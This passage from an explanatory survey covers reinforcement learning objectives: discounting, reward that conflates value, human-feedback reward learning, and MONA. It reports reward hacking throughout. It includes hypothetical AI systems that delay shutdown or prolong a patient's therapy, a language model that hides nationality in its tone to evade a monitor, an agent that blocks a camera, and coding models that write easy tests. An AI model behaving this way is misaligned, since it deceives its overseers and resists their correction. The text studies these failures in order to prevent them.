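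A high enough γ removes the disagreement. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ from some critical value up to, but not including, 1. Every environment with finitely many states and actions has such a policy, and that policy also maximises average reward. The critical value in the two-loop task is 0.5. If the loops were longer and the reward of 2 came k steps later than the reward of 1, the critical value would be 0.5 to the power 1/k, which is 0.933 for a delay of 10 steps and 0.9993 for 1,000.

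A designer therefore needs to know how long actions take to have an effect, but can rarely tell in advance. Naik and colleagues add that most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1, so choosing a very high value to be safe may make the agent impossible to train.

Dewanto and Gallagher share many of these doubts about discounting, but they also point out that average reward ignores everything that happens only a finite number of times. On the six-cell grid, if the agent stays at the goal with a reward of 0 after arriving, the direct and wavering policies both average 0. In a data centre, a controller that damages equipment before settling into a good routine has the same average reward as one that reaches the routine safely. Discounting with a γ above the critical value can distinguish between these policies.

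Average-reward algorithms also have to either estimate whether every policy ends up circulating in a single set of states or make an assumption about it. If there are several such sets, the average can depend on where the agent starts. Errors also no longer shrink by a factor of γ, so the simplest form of value iteration may fail to converge. Naik and colleagues point to average-reward algorithms with convergence guarantees but acknowledge that much work remains.

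Naik and colleagues allow discounting inside an algorithm for the sake of convergence, as long as average reward remains the objective. The damaged equipment is a harder problem for their position because it concerns the task itself. A designer who cares about one-off losses needs an objective that captures more than average reward.

### Discounting a language model's reasoning

Language models trained to reason write out long working before they answer, which takes time and money. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) uses a discount factor to shorten this working. It treats each token, a word or part of a word, as one step. An automatic checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without discounting, the expected return is the probability of a correct answer, so length has no effect as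 long as the answer fits within the limit.

With discounting, a correct answer that takes T steps is worth γ^(T−1). For γ close to 1, the expected return is approximately

J ≈ p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)],

where p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the mean length of the correct ones. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, in this setting, a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest p available and, among policies with that p, the smallest L.

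If γ is too low, the model can get a higher return by giving shorter, less accurate answers. Suppose it can write 1,000 tokens and be right 60% of the time, or 200 tokens and be right 50% of the time. At γ = 0.999, the expected return is about 0.22 for the long answer and 0.41 for the short one. The long answer has the higher return only if γ is above about 0.9998.

Discounting is similar to applying a small penalty per token, but only correct answers get less reward for being longer. A wrong answer gets 0 at any length, so the model gains nothing by failing quickly, unlike the robot that jumped into the pit to avoid further step penalties.

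Ayoub and colleagues discounted only the correctness reward, based only on the number of reasoning tokens, so the model had no incentive to cut the formatting or the final answer. They report that responses became substantially shorter on GSM8K, MATH and other math datasets, while accuracy matched that of undiscounted training. The discounted training runs generated more answers to keep the total number of tokens comparable, so the result applies to equal token budgets, not equal numbers of attempts.

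These tests used single answers to mathematics problems. If an agent works over many turns with tools, the designer also has to decide what counts as a step. Discounting per token would favour shorter reasoning, while discounting per tool call would favour fewer calls, even if the agent had to reason longer before each one.

### Preferences that no single discount factor fits

Pitis asks whether one fixed discount factor can represent every reasonable set of preferences, and uses a walk along a cliff to argue that it can't. There are three parallel paths, and the agent can jump down one level at a time but never climb back. Pitis assigns these utilities, which say how good each plan is as a whole:

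| Plan | Starting on the high path | Starting on the middle path |
|---|---|---|
| Stay there forever | 50 | 0 |
| Go down to the low path at once | 70 | 80 |
| Stay one step, then go down | 60 | 70 |

Suppose a reward function with a fixed γ produces the utilities in the table. Staying one step on the high path and then going down is worth 60, and going down at once is worth 70, so the reward for a step along the high path must be 60 − 70γ. By the same reasoning, the reward for a step along the middle path must be 70 − 80γ, which is higher by 10(1 − γ). Staying in the middle forever should therefore be worth 10 more than staying high forever, whatever γ is, but in the table it is worth 50 less.

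Pitis then asks what rational preferences do require and proposes seven axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility. The others say that actions the agent never gets to take don't matter, that the agent's plans stay consistent after it acts, and that sufficiently distant events have almost no effect on utility. From these Pitis derives

U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × mean of U(s′),

where the discount Γ can differ between states and actions. It can even exceed 1 in places, as long as the distant future eventually loses its weight. The cliff utilities fit this formula. A step along the high path can have a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, which makes staying there worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, while a step along the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875.

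The example shows that such preferences are consistent, but it doesn't show that anybody has them. Pitis chose the utilities and acknowledges that there is no obvious way to ask people about plans like these. Evidence on real people doesn't favour a fixed discount factor either. Pitis cites a review by the economists Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, who found little empirical support for discounted utility as a model of human behaviour.

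A fixed discount factor can still lead to the right behaviour if the agent learns perfectly. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1 there is a reward function under which the best policy and its value are correct. On the cliff, an agent with that reward function should go straight down to the low path. But the reward function may rank other policies wrongly. At γ = 0.9, it gives staying high forever a value of −30, and jumping to the middle and staying there a value of −20. An agent that never discovers the low path would leave a path whose true value is 50 for one whose true value is 0.

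## When the value of a state is paid as reward

If a designer includes part of a state's value in that state's own reward, the agent receives that part on every visit, even if it never collects the later rewards that made the state valuable. P25 made this mistake in the Hungry Thirsty study by rewarding the agent for not being thirsty.

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy call this conflating reward with value. They study how much conflation a reward function can contain before behaviour goes wrong, and show that in some environments a small amount makes the worst policy optimal.

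### Measuring the confusion

Let R be the true reward function, R̂ the proxy, and V* the value of each state under the best policy. The proxy conflates reward and value if

c × R̂ + k = (1 − β) × R + β × V*

for some positive number c, some constant k, and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. Near 0 the proxy is almost pure reward, and at 1 it is pure value. The numbers c and k allow for rescaling and for an added constant. Neither changes the ranking of policies here, because the agent maximises its average reward in a task that never ends.

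To keep values finite in such a task, V* counts each future reward minus r*, the best average the agent can achieve.

### The three-state example

The example has a common state with a reward of 0, a middle state with a reward of −1 and a goal with a large reward M. The agent can stay in the common state or try to leave, and each attempt takes it to the middle state with a small probability ε. In the middle state, it can stay or move to the goal. The goal always leads back to the common state.

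With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a full circuit lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. The total reward over a circuit is 20 − 1 = 19, so r* is 19/102, or about 0.19 per step. Only differences in value matter, so we can set the value of the common state to 0. The value of the middle state is then 19 − 2r*, or about 18.6, and the value of the goal is about 19.8.

Suppose a designer sees that the middle state is the only way to the goal and gives it a reward of +1 instead of −1. This looks like a small incentive compared with the reward of 20 for the goal.

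| Policy | Time in middle state | Time at goal | True average | Proxy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep making the circuit | 1% | 1% | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay in the middle state | 100% | 0% | −1 | 1 |
| Stay in the common state | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

An agent trained on the proxy should go to the middle state and stay there. Its proxy average rises from 0.21 to 1, while its true average falls from 0.19 to −1, the lowest any policy can get. An agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to stay or move would do better, with a true average of about 0.09.

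As with the reward loops, a low discount factor can hide the fault. With γ = 0.9, staying in the middle state is worth 10 and moving on is worth about 20, so the agent moves on. With γ = 0.99, staying is worth 100 and moving on is worth about 41, so it stays.

### How little is enough

The proxy with +1 in the middle has a β of about 0.10. The next table varies β, with c set to 1 and k to 0.

| β | Proxy reward per step for staying in the middle | Proxy average for the circuit | True average of the better policy |
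|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.20 | −1 |
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.21 | −1 |
| 1 | 18.6 | 0.38 | −1 |

The optimum jumps from one corner of the visitation polytope to another at a β of about 0.061.

Theorem 1 generalises this to other values of M and ε, assuming that β is at least some fixed minimum, β*, however small. If M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has an average true reward of −1.

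The proof compares the two policies. Staying in the middle beats the circuit when

R̂(middle) − R̂(common) > ε/(1 + ε) × [R̂(goal) − R̂(common)].

With ε = 0.01, staying in the middle state earns more than the circuit once the middle state's proxy reward is about 1% of the way from the common state's to the goal's. Conflating value with reward easily raises it that far. The goal is one move away, so the middle state's value is nearly M, and adding a share β of that value brings its proxy reward to roughly βM − 1. The circuit averages only about εM because the agent reaches the goal so rarely. Staying therefore earns more once β exceeds roughly ε + 1/M.

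In the example, this rule of thumb gives 0.06, close to the exact figure. With M = 200 and ε = 0.001 it gives 0.006, so a β of less than 1% would be enough. The proof uses looser bounds, which for β* = 0.1 require M above 900 and ε below 0.033, so behaviour can go wrong well before the theorem guarantees it.

### Which environments are fragile

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to this mistake:

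- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

Changing the example shows why both conditions matter. If the agent can always leave the common state at once (ε = 1), the circuit takes three steps. With +1 in the middle state, the circuit averages 7 per step, compared with 1 for staying there. Even β = 1 does no harm, since the circuit earns 6.67 and staying earns 6.33. If ε remains 0.01 but the agent can't stay in the middle state, the +1 only adds a small bonus to each circuit.

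The first property also explains why, in Hungry Thirsty, the safe reward for waiting at the water fell as the food got farther away. The agent could spend less time fed.

### How comparisons turn value into reward

The same confusion can arise when nobody writes the rewards by hand. In a common method, people watch pairs of short clips of behaviour and pick the better one, and an algorithm looks for the reward function that best explains their choices. It assumes that

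P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(total R̂ in clip 1 − total R̂ in clip 2),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a difference in score into a probability. Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that people also consider what will happen after the clip ends. For example, someone comparing two clips that stop partway through a chess game will consider who is likely to win from there. In their model, a person scores a clip by its rewards plus the value the person assigns to its last state.

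Theorem 2 of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* derives what the common method learns from such a person. Suppose each comparison shows two single steps from the same state, such as staying in the middle state and moving from there to the goal. The starting state adds the same amount to both scores, so the person's choice depends only on V(goal) − V(middle). The algorithm has no term for value, so it models the choice using R̂(goal) − R̂(middle). With unlimited data, the best fit makes these two differences equal. If the comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states, then R̂ equals V plus a constant.

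The algorithm has therefore learned value and labelled it reward. If the person's values are mistaken, it learns the mistakes. If they are correct, β is 1, and a further theorem shows that the agent in the three-state example stays in the middle whenever M is above about 1.01 (for ε = 0.01). The circuit is worth making only if M is above 1, so this result covers nearly every case of interest.

The assumption of unlimited data is a strong one. Under this model, a person would prefer the common state to the middle state only about once in 120 million comparisons, so no real dataset could measure the difference of 18.6 in their values. But the agent goes wrong as soon as the middle state is 1% of the way up the scale, which would take far less data to learn. The argument has a bigger gap for longer clips. With these, the algorithm learns a blend of reward and value, and the three researchers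 say that severe misalignment follows, but the theorem covers only single steps.

### The ladder and the window

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. A neural network learned the rewards from up to 6,800 comparisons of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program made the comparisons using the game's own score.

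Normally the network kept learning from new comparisons while the agent trained. In a separate test, the researchers froze the network from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents trained in the normal way. The network gave them more and more reward while their game scores plummeted.

Ibarz and colleagues published videos of these failures, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes two of them. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stays on the top rung. In Private Eye, a suspect is hiding in a window, and the agent walks left and right below it instead of jumping up to catch him. It sometimes jumps but misses. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy suspect that the network rewarded near misses, a fault they regard as separate from conflation.

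The ladder is the better match, because the video shows a high proxy reward as the agent climbs. But human foresight probably didn't cause that reward, because the frozen networks appear to have learned from the program, which judged clips only by points scored. Ibarz and colleagues point instead to the timing of the learned rewards. A clip in which the agent takes the key also shows the moments before, and comparing whole clips doesn't reveal which moment earned the points. The network can then reward approaching the key as well as taking it. This has the same effect as conflation, but Theorem 2 doesn't describe how it arises.

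The runs with human annotators provide better evidence about people. Ibarz and colleagues told the annotators to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but in Pong and Breakout they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. The agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit from the restart. Annotators also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless behaviour.

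Persistent failures of this kind appeared only with frozen networks. When the network kept learning, annotators could rate the bad behaviour lower as soon as it became common.

### Two hypothetical cases

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy also describe two hypothetical cases outside games, which appear in Infanger's slides for a talk on *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. In one, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts by asking a patient to resist a compulsion, such as checking a lock, for a minute or so, and then builds up to longer periods. If the therapist's reward function was learned from comparisons of professional transcripts, it may reward each short success. A cured patient leaves, which ends the rewards, so the therapist can get more reward by asking for short successes forever.

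The case has both properties of a fragile environment, because a cure happens at most once per patient and a minute of restraint is easy to repeat. A provider would presumably notice and correct this fault. The three researchers reply that the therapist might then settle on another intermediate step, which would also need correcting.

In the other case, a user wants to shut down an AI system. The system is rewarded for steps towards shutting down, because those steps are valuable to the user, so it stays on to take more of them. This requires a step that the system can repeat, such as saving its work. If each step were rewarded only once, the system would eventually have no reason to delay. The usual worry is different, namely that a system will resist shutdown because it can't achieve its goals once it is off.

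### How far the argument reaches

Theorem 1 covers only one environment with three states. Its two properties are a reasonable guide to other environments, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy leave a general theorem to future work. As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a reply or tested how often the problem occurs in practice.

They also acknowledge that their definition is probably too restrictive for real settings, where confusion is unlikely to be an exact mixture. For example, P25's reward function depends only on hunger and thirst, while the value of a state also depends on how far the agent is from the food. Any mixture that includes value would also depend on distance, so P25's function has no β, even though it has the fault that β is supposed to measure. The inequality in the proof is more useful here because it applies to any proxy in the three-state example,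 including proxies that are not mixtures.

The size of β can also be misleading, because a small β does not always mean slight conflation. In a task where the effects of an action last for 100 steps, values may vary 100 times as much as rewards, and a β of 0.05 would then make value the larger part of the proxy.

Rewarding intermediate steps can also help the agent learn faster. In Beamrider, one of the nine Atari games, human comparisons produced better play than the program's comparisons did, probably because the annotators rewarded useful intermediate steps. The three-state example refutes only the general claim that such rewards are harmless because they guide the agent along the route a person would take.

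In a later paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the same researchers (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) make a broader argument about any fixed reward function that scores outcomes. The argument does not depend on confusing means with ends. They call most known cases of reward hacking benign, but prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, much as the coin-tossing agent does better than the optimised one in the three-state example. They conclude that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount would avoid the catastrophe and still produce valuable results.

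### Learning reward and value separately

If learning from comparisons goes wrong because the model of people's choices has no term for value, one remedy is to add one. Marklund and Van Roy fit two functions to people's choices, one for reward and one for the value of the last state, and train the agent only on the reward function. The value function can then account for what people expect to happen after the last state, so the reward function doesn't have to.

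An experiment tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed that walls block the robot, while the other believed that it could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two people often preferred different clips, but the algorithm recovered the same reward function from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

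Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because the value of that state cancels out. In the three-state example, one clip could show the agent spending two steps in the middle state, and the other could show it spending two steps in the common state before moving to the middle. The first scores −2 plus the value of the middle state, and the second scores 0 plus the same value. A person who follows the model picks the second clip 88% of the time, and this preference shows that the middle state has a negative reward.

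These simulated people chose exactly as the algorithm assumed, but real people may not. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) also recommends that agents keep learning about the reward as they act, because data gathered in advance may not be enough in a complex environment. The Atari results support this advice, although somebody has to keep comparing clips of the agent for as long as it learns.

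## Human feedback as a judgement of actions

In some systems, instead of writing a reward function in advance, a person watches the agent and presses one key to reward it and another to punish it. How the agent should use the key presses depends on what the person means by them. A trainer who rewards a robot for turning towards a door is probably judging the turn, and that judgement already accounts for where the turn will lead. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent instead treats the key press as one reward in the total it tries to maximise.

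### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, describe a framework called TAMER, which acts on each judgement directly and never adds them up. It has three parts. The first works out which action a key press refers to. People take a moment to react, so TAMER spreads each signal over the last few steps, using an estimate of the trainer's delay. The second fits a model H(s, a) that predicts the trainer's feedback for each action in each state. The third chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback:

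action in state s = the a that maximises H(s, a).

This is the same as setting γ to 0. It reduces reinforcement learning to supervised learning, which is the usually easier problem of predicting labels from examples. The agent doesn't look ahead, but its behaviour can still be far-sighted because the trainer does. If the trainer approves of a step away from the goal to get round a wall, H is high for that step and the agent takes it.

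Other projects in which agents learned from human trainers also discounted future reward heavily. Most used a γ between 0.7 and 0.9. One used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept 13% of its weight. Nobody had pointed out the pattern until Knox and Stone compared these projects.

### Positive circuits

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) attribute the pattern to trainers' generosity. They looked at 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these, 45 gave more reward than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines a game, yet their trainers gave them more reward than punishment.

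With feedback this positive, some loop of behaviour probably earns more reward than punishment each time the agent repeats it. Knox and Stone call this a positive circuit. The trainer creates it by accident, and with a key that gives only 1 per press, the trainer would struggle to make the goal worth more than the loop to a far-sighted agent.

To test this, they froze the feedback models of 19 trainers from the car task and trained new agents on each, with discount factors from 0 to 1. The car had 400 steps to reach the top of the hill. At γ = 1 all 19 agents finished training with the worst possible score, and at γ = 0.99 18 of them did. All 19 collected more predicted reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The researchers watched five of the γ = 1 agents, all of which were going in circles. The agents often did well early in training, then got worse as they learned to maximise the sum of predicted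 rewards.

These trainers had given their feedback to short-sighted agents and might have treated far-sighted ones differently. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which they fixed γ before training began. They recruited 42 people online to teach a robot to cross a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Each session ended when the robot reached the goal five times or took 300 steps. Success fell steadily as γ rose from 0 to 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was clear (p = 0.0006), but the groups of 7 to 10 people were too small to show whether γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 differed.

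Afterwards, 35 of the 42 feedback models contained a positive circuit. Half of the trainers who had punished more than they rewarded had still created one. Trainers would have to avoid every such circuit for γ = 1 to be safe, and Knox and Stone doubt that people can do this naturally.

### When the goal leads back to the start

The problem can also be solved without making the robot short-sighted. Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, repeated the grid experiment with one change. The algorithm treated reaching the goal as a step back to the start, so the run never ended.

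The six-cell grid with +1 for each move towards the goal shows why this helps. Stepping back and forth between C and B averages 0.5 per step, so a far-sighted agent earns more by doing this than by reaching a goal that ends the run. If the goal instead leads straight back to A, repeatedly walking the direct route averages 1 per step, and the best policy is to reach the goal as often as possible. A trainer who is generous with every reward also does no harm, because adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends.

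In the experiment, the 107 participants who remained after exclusions had similar success at every γ below 1, and the rate of full success was highest at γ = 0.99. Knox and Stone call this the first successful far-sighted learning from human reward.

The far-sighted agents had also learned more about the task. Knox and Stone started the successfully trained agents from each of ten cells off the usual route, and 18 of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 reached the goal from all ten. They then blocked the route two cells before the goal. Nine of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1, and none at lower values. An agent with γ = 0 learns only which moves the trainer approved of, not where those moves were meant to lead.

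This success depended on nearly perfect planning, which is possible on a small grid. The algorithm updated the value of every cell about 40 times between steps. Most algorithms for larger tasks concentrate on states near the agent. When Knox and Stone used one of these with γ = 0.99, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. They suspect that positive feedback makes familiar states look better than unexplored ones, whose values start at zero. Removing the end of the task solved the problem in theory, but generous feedback still slowed an agent that could plan only locally.

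### Incentives or messages

Positive circuits show that people's rewards don't suit an agent that sums them, but they don't show what people mean by those rewards. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compares two possibilities. A teacher may use rewards as incentives, expecting the learner to collect as many as it can, or as messages about which actions are correct.

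A learner that reads feedback as messages tries to infer the policy the teacher has in mind, π*. After actions a₁, a₂, … in states s₁, s₂, … and feedback f₁, f₂, …, it calculates

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

A learner that interprets feedback as a judgement of its actions becomes more certain that a step is correct when it gets a second treat for it, whereas a learner that maximises reward gains a reason to repeat the step.

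Participants taught a virtual dog to walk to a house on a grid of nine tiles. The path ran up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles were a garden the dog had to avoid. In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on 24 separate moves, each by a different dog. The scale ran from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

Ho and colleagues then looked for positive loops, which a reward-seeking dog would exploit. They also asked participants which combinations of reward and punishment a dog would accept, such as two scoldings followed by three praises, so the test didn't rely only on the numbers. By this standard, 36 of the 39 people created at least one positive loop. A dog that walked three steps along the path and cut back through the garden to the start would have earned a net 1.2 on average. The wording of the scale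 made little difference in a second study, where 36 of 40 people created a loop when the options were physical, such as a shock or a biscuit, and 35 of 40 did when the options were all scolding or praise.

The feedback followed two main patterns. Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the message hypothesis predicts. Sixteen rewarded any step onto the path, even if it led away from the house. They were scoring states, as most of the reinforcement learning experts had done in Hungry Thirsty. Ho and colleagues had not predicted this pattern and suggest that these people may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching the rest. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against incentives than for any single kind of message.

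In three further studies, 540 people in total trained agents that actually learned from their feedback. Some agents maximised reward and others inferred the intended policy. Nearly all learned to stay on the path, but only those that inferred the policy went into the house reliably. The reward maximisers walked up and down the path collecting praise. Agents that planned with a model of the grid, and so maximised reward more effectively, were generally harder to teach than agents that learned by trial and error. Simulated teachers that reserved the large reward for entering the house could train every type of agent, so the task was not too hard for the agents to learn.

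When an agent exploited the teachers' praise for steps along the path, they didn't reduce it. In the 2012 grid experiment, by contrast, trainers gave far-sighted agents a lower ratio of reward to punishment, and one trainer reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. The two results are compatible because the ratio includes punishment for bad moves, which agents that go in circles make more often, whereas Ho and colleagues measured only the rewards for correct intermediate steps.

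People reduce these rewards as a learner improves. In one study, the researchers programmed the virtual dog to improve and then to perform perfectly for seven days. By the end, the total reward for the loop through the garden was no longer reliably above zero, although participants still rewarded the steps along the path. Ten short training days may not show what a teacher would do after weeks of failure, but an agent that needs its teacher to discover the problem will learn slowly at best.

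### Comparing clips by regret

The same question arises when people compare clips of behaviour instead of rewarding single actions. The common method assumes that a person prefers the clip with the larger sum of rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox and others proposed that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. This shortfall is called regret. If moves have certain results and there is no discounting,

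regret = V*(first state) − [sum of rewards + V*(last state)],

where V* is the value of a state under the best policy. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 is then

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1),

where σ is the same curve as before.

Three clips from the six-cell grid show how this differs from the alternatives. Each clip lasts two steps, with a reward of −1 per step. The fourth column uses the model by Marklund and Van Roy, in which people add the value of the last state.

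| Clip | What happens | Sum of rewards | Sum plus value of last cell | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B to C | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | C to B to A | −2 | −5 | 4 |
| 3 | C, bump into the wall, then the goal | −2 | −2 | 1 |

The summed-reward model predicts an even split for every pair, although most people would surely prefer walking towards the goal to walking away from it. The regret model predicts that 98% will prefer clip 1 to clip 2, and that 73% will prefer clip 1 to clip 3 because clip 1 contains no mistake. If people add the value of the last cell to the summed reward, 73% will instead prefer clip 3 to clip 1, because clip 3 ends at the goal. Clip 3 also began next to the goal, but this model doesn't account for how far away a clip starts.

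Regret can also be written as a sum over actions. Each action contributes the negative of its optimal advantage, which is its advantage under the best policy. In clip 2, both moves have an optimal advantage of −2, so the regret is 4. This version still works when moves have uncertain results, because it measures each decision and excludes the luck that follows.

In tests with people, the regret model described their choices better than the summed-reward model and needed fewer comparisons to learn a useful reward function. These results come from the paper that proposed the model, which left tests with deep learning to future work. The model also assumes that people know the value of the best behaviour, which is easy on a small grid but much harder in a game or job they can't do well.

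### Advantage used as reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked what happens if people compare regret but the algorithm assumes that they compare summed reward. Both models have the same form,

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(sum of g over clip 1 − sum of g over clip 2),

where g is a score for each step. An algorithm that fits g to people's choices does the same calculation under either model. If people compare summed reward, g is the reward. If they compare regret, g is the optimal advantage, and a designer who calls it a reward has mislabelled it.

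If the algorithm learns g exactly, the mistake does not change the best policy. Optimal advantage is never above zero, and every state has at least one action whose advantage is exactly zero. The highest possible sum is therefore zero, and an agent reaches it only by choosing a best action every time. This holds for any discount factor. On the six-cell grid, going from B back to A scores −2 and returning to B scores 0, so the agent loses 2 on each loop.

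This result is much better than when value is mistaken for reward. In the three-state example, using value as reward gave the agent a reward of 18.6 for each step it stayed in the middle state. The optimal advantage of staying there is −1.19, because advantage compares staying with moving on to the goal.

With real data, the algorithm learns only an approximation. Knox and colleagues show that using this approximation as a reward can change behaviour if the best action in some state no longer scores exactly zero. The amount of damage depends on the most rewarding loop.

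The damage can come from a constant added to every score. If both clips in each pair have the same length, the constant doesn't change the difference between their totals, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. Suppose the algorithm learns the right advantages plus 1.1. In C, finishing then scores 1.1 and bumping into the wall scores −1 + 1.1 = 0.1. An agent that picks the action with the highest score still finishes, but one that maximises the sum of scores with γ = 0.99 never does, because bumping into the wall forever earns 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

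Knox and colleagues conclude that treating the learned advantage as reward can work reasonably well under certain conditions, which may explain why the common method often succeeds. They still recommend choosing the action with the highest learned advantage, because this is simpler and needs no further reinforcement learning once the scores are known.

They apply the same reasoning to chatbots. Developers of systems such as ChatGPT learned a reward function from human comparisons and then trained the model to maximise the score of each reply separately, even in conversations with several turns. If the score were a true reward, this would mean setting γ to 0 and ignoring the rest of the conversation. If the score is an advantage, the people who made the comparisons have already considered where the reply will lead, and maximising each score separately is correct.

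### Counting the future more than once

In all these cases, a score that already includes future reward should not be summed over later steps. Suppose the six-cell grid gives −1 per step and a bonus of 10 for reaching the goal. An overseer scores each move by the total reward from that move onward if the agent then takes the shortest route. The moves on the direct route score 7, 8 and 9.

An agent that picks the highest score in each cell goes straight to the goal. An agent that adds up the scores gets 24 on the direct route, but 7 + 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 = 37 if it steps back from B to A once. The detour raises the total because each score includes the bonus, so the bonus is in the first total three times and in the second five times, although the agent reaches the goal once on either route.

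Exact optimal advantage is safe to sum because it subtracts what the agent could already expect before the move. The direct route then totals 0 and the detour totals −2. But even here, summing adds nothing useful and makes the agent more sensitive to errors in the scores.

### MONA

TAMER leaves out look-ahead because the trainer has already supplied it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent gets a high return from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. An overseer might not notice this kind of reward hacking.

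MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". It replaces the expected later rewards with an overseer's approval, so in each state the agent maximises

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to help. If a step's sole benefit is to make a later reward easier to exploit, training gives the agent no reason to take it.

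Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments. In the first, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another model scores whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. As an invented example, suppose easy and thorough tests both score 0.9, while the code passes 95% of the easy tests and 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits test-writing with both the score and the pass rate, so easy tests earn 1.85 and thorough tests 1.5. MONA credits it with only the score, which is 0.9 in both cases, so the model gains nothing by making the tests easier.

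In the experiment, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote tests that were correct but too simple. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA model, but its code did worse on thorough held-out tests. Both models received the same step rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code affected the training of the test-writing step.

In the second environment, a language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text. By design, nationality always predicted the right answer in the data, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and an otherwise identical English applicant's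 finances with more doubt, then used that difference to decide. The model trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

The third is a grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so without discounting, blocking the camera and pushing in a second box increases the return if this takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead did this, but the MONA agent did not.

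All three environments are artificial, and the two with language models last only two steps. To leave room for improvement in the coding task, the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. The loan experiment also provides little evidence about the quality of approval. At one point the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's signal, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The results for ordinary reinforcement learning hardly changed, probably because the model already tended to leave nationality out.

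The grid world is a better test of approval because the researchers could add noise to the approval. The less accurate the approval was, the further ahead the agent had to plan to finish the task, but when it planned too far ahead, it used the camera trick again. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without the trick at some intermediate planning horizon.

### What short-sighted training gives up

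MONA works only if approval reflects what the overseer expects to happen, rather than what happened. Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each rewritten loan application by passing it to a frozen copy of the model and checking its decision. The agent being trained no longer had a reason to cooperate with its own later steps, but it learned to influence the frozen copy through tone, and nationality affected decisions again. If the overseer observes the final reward and works backwards from it to score earlier actions, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

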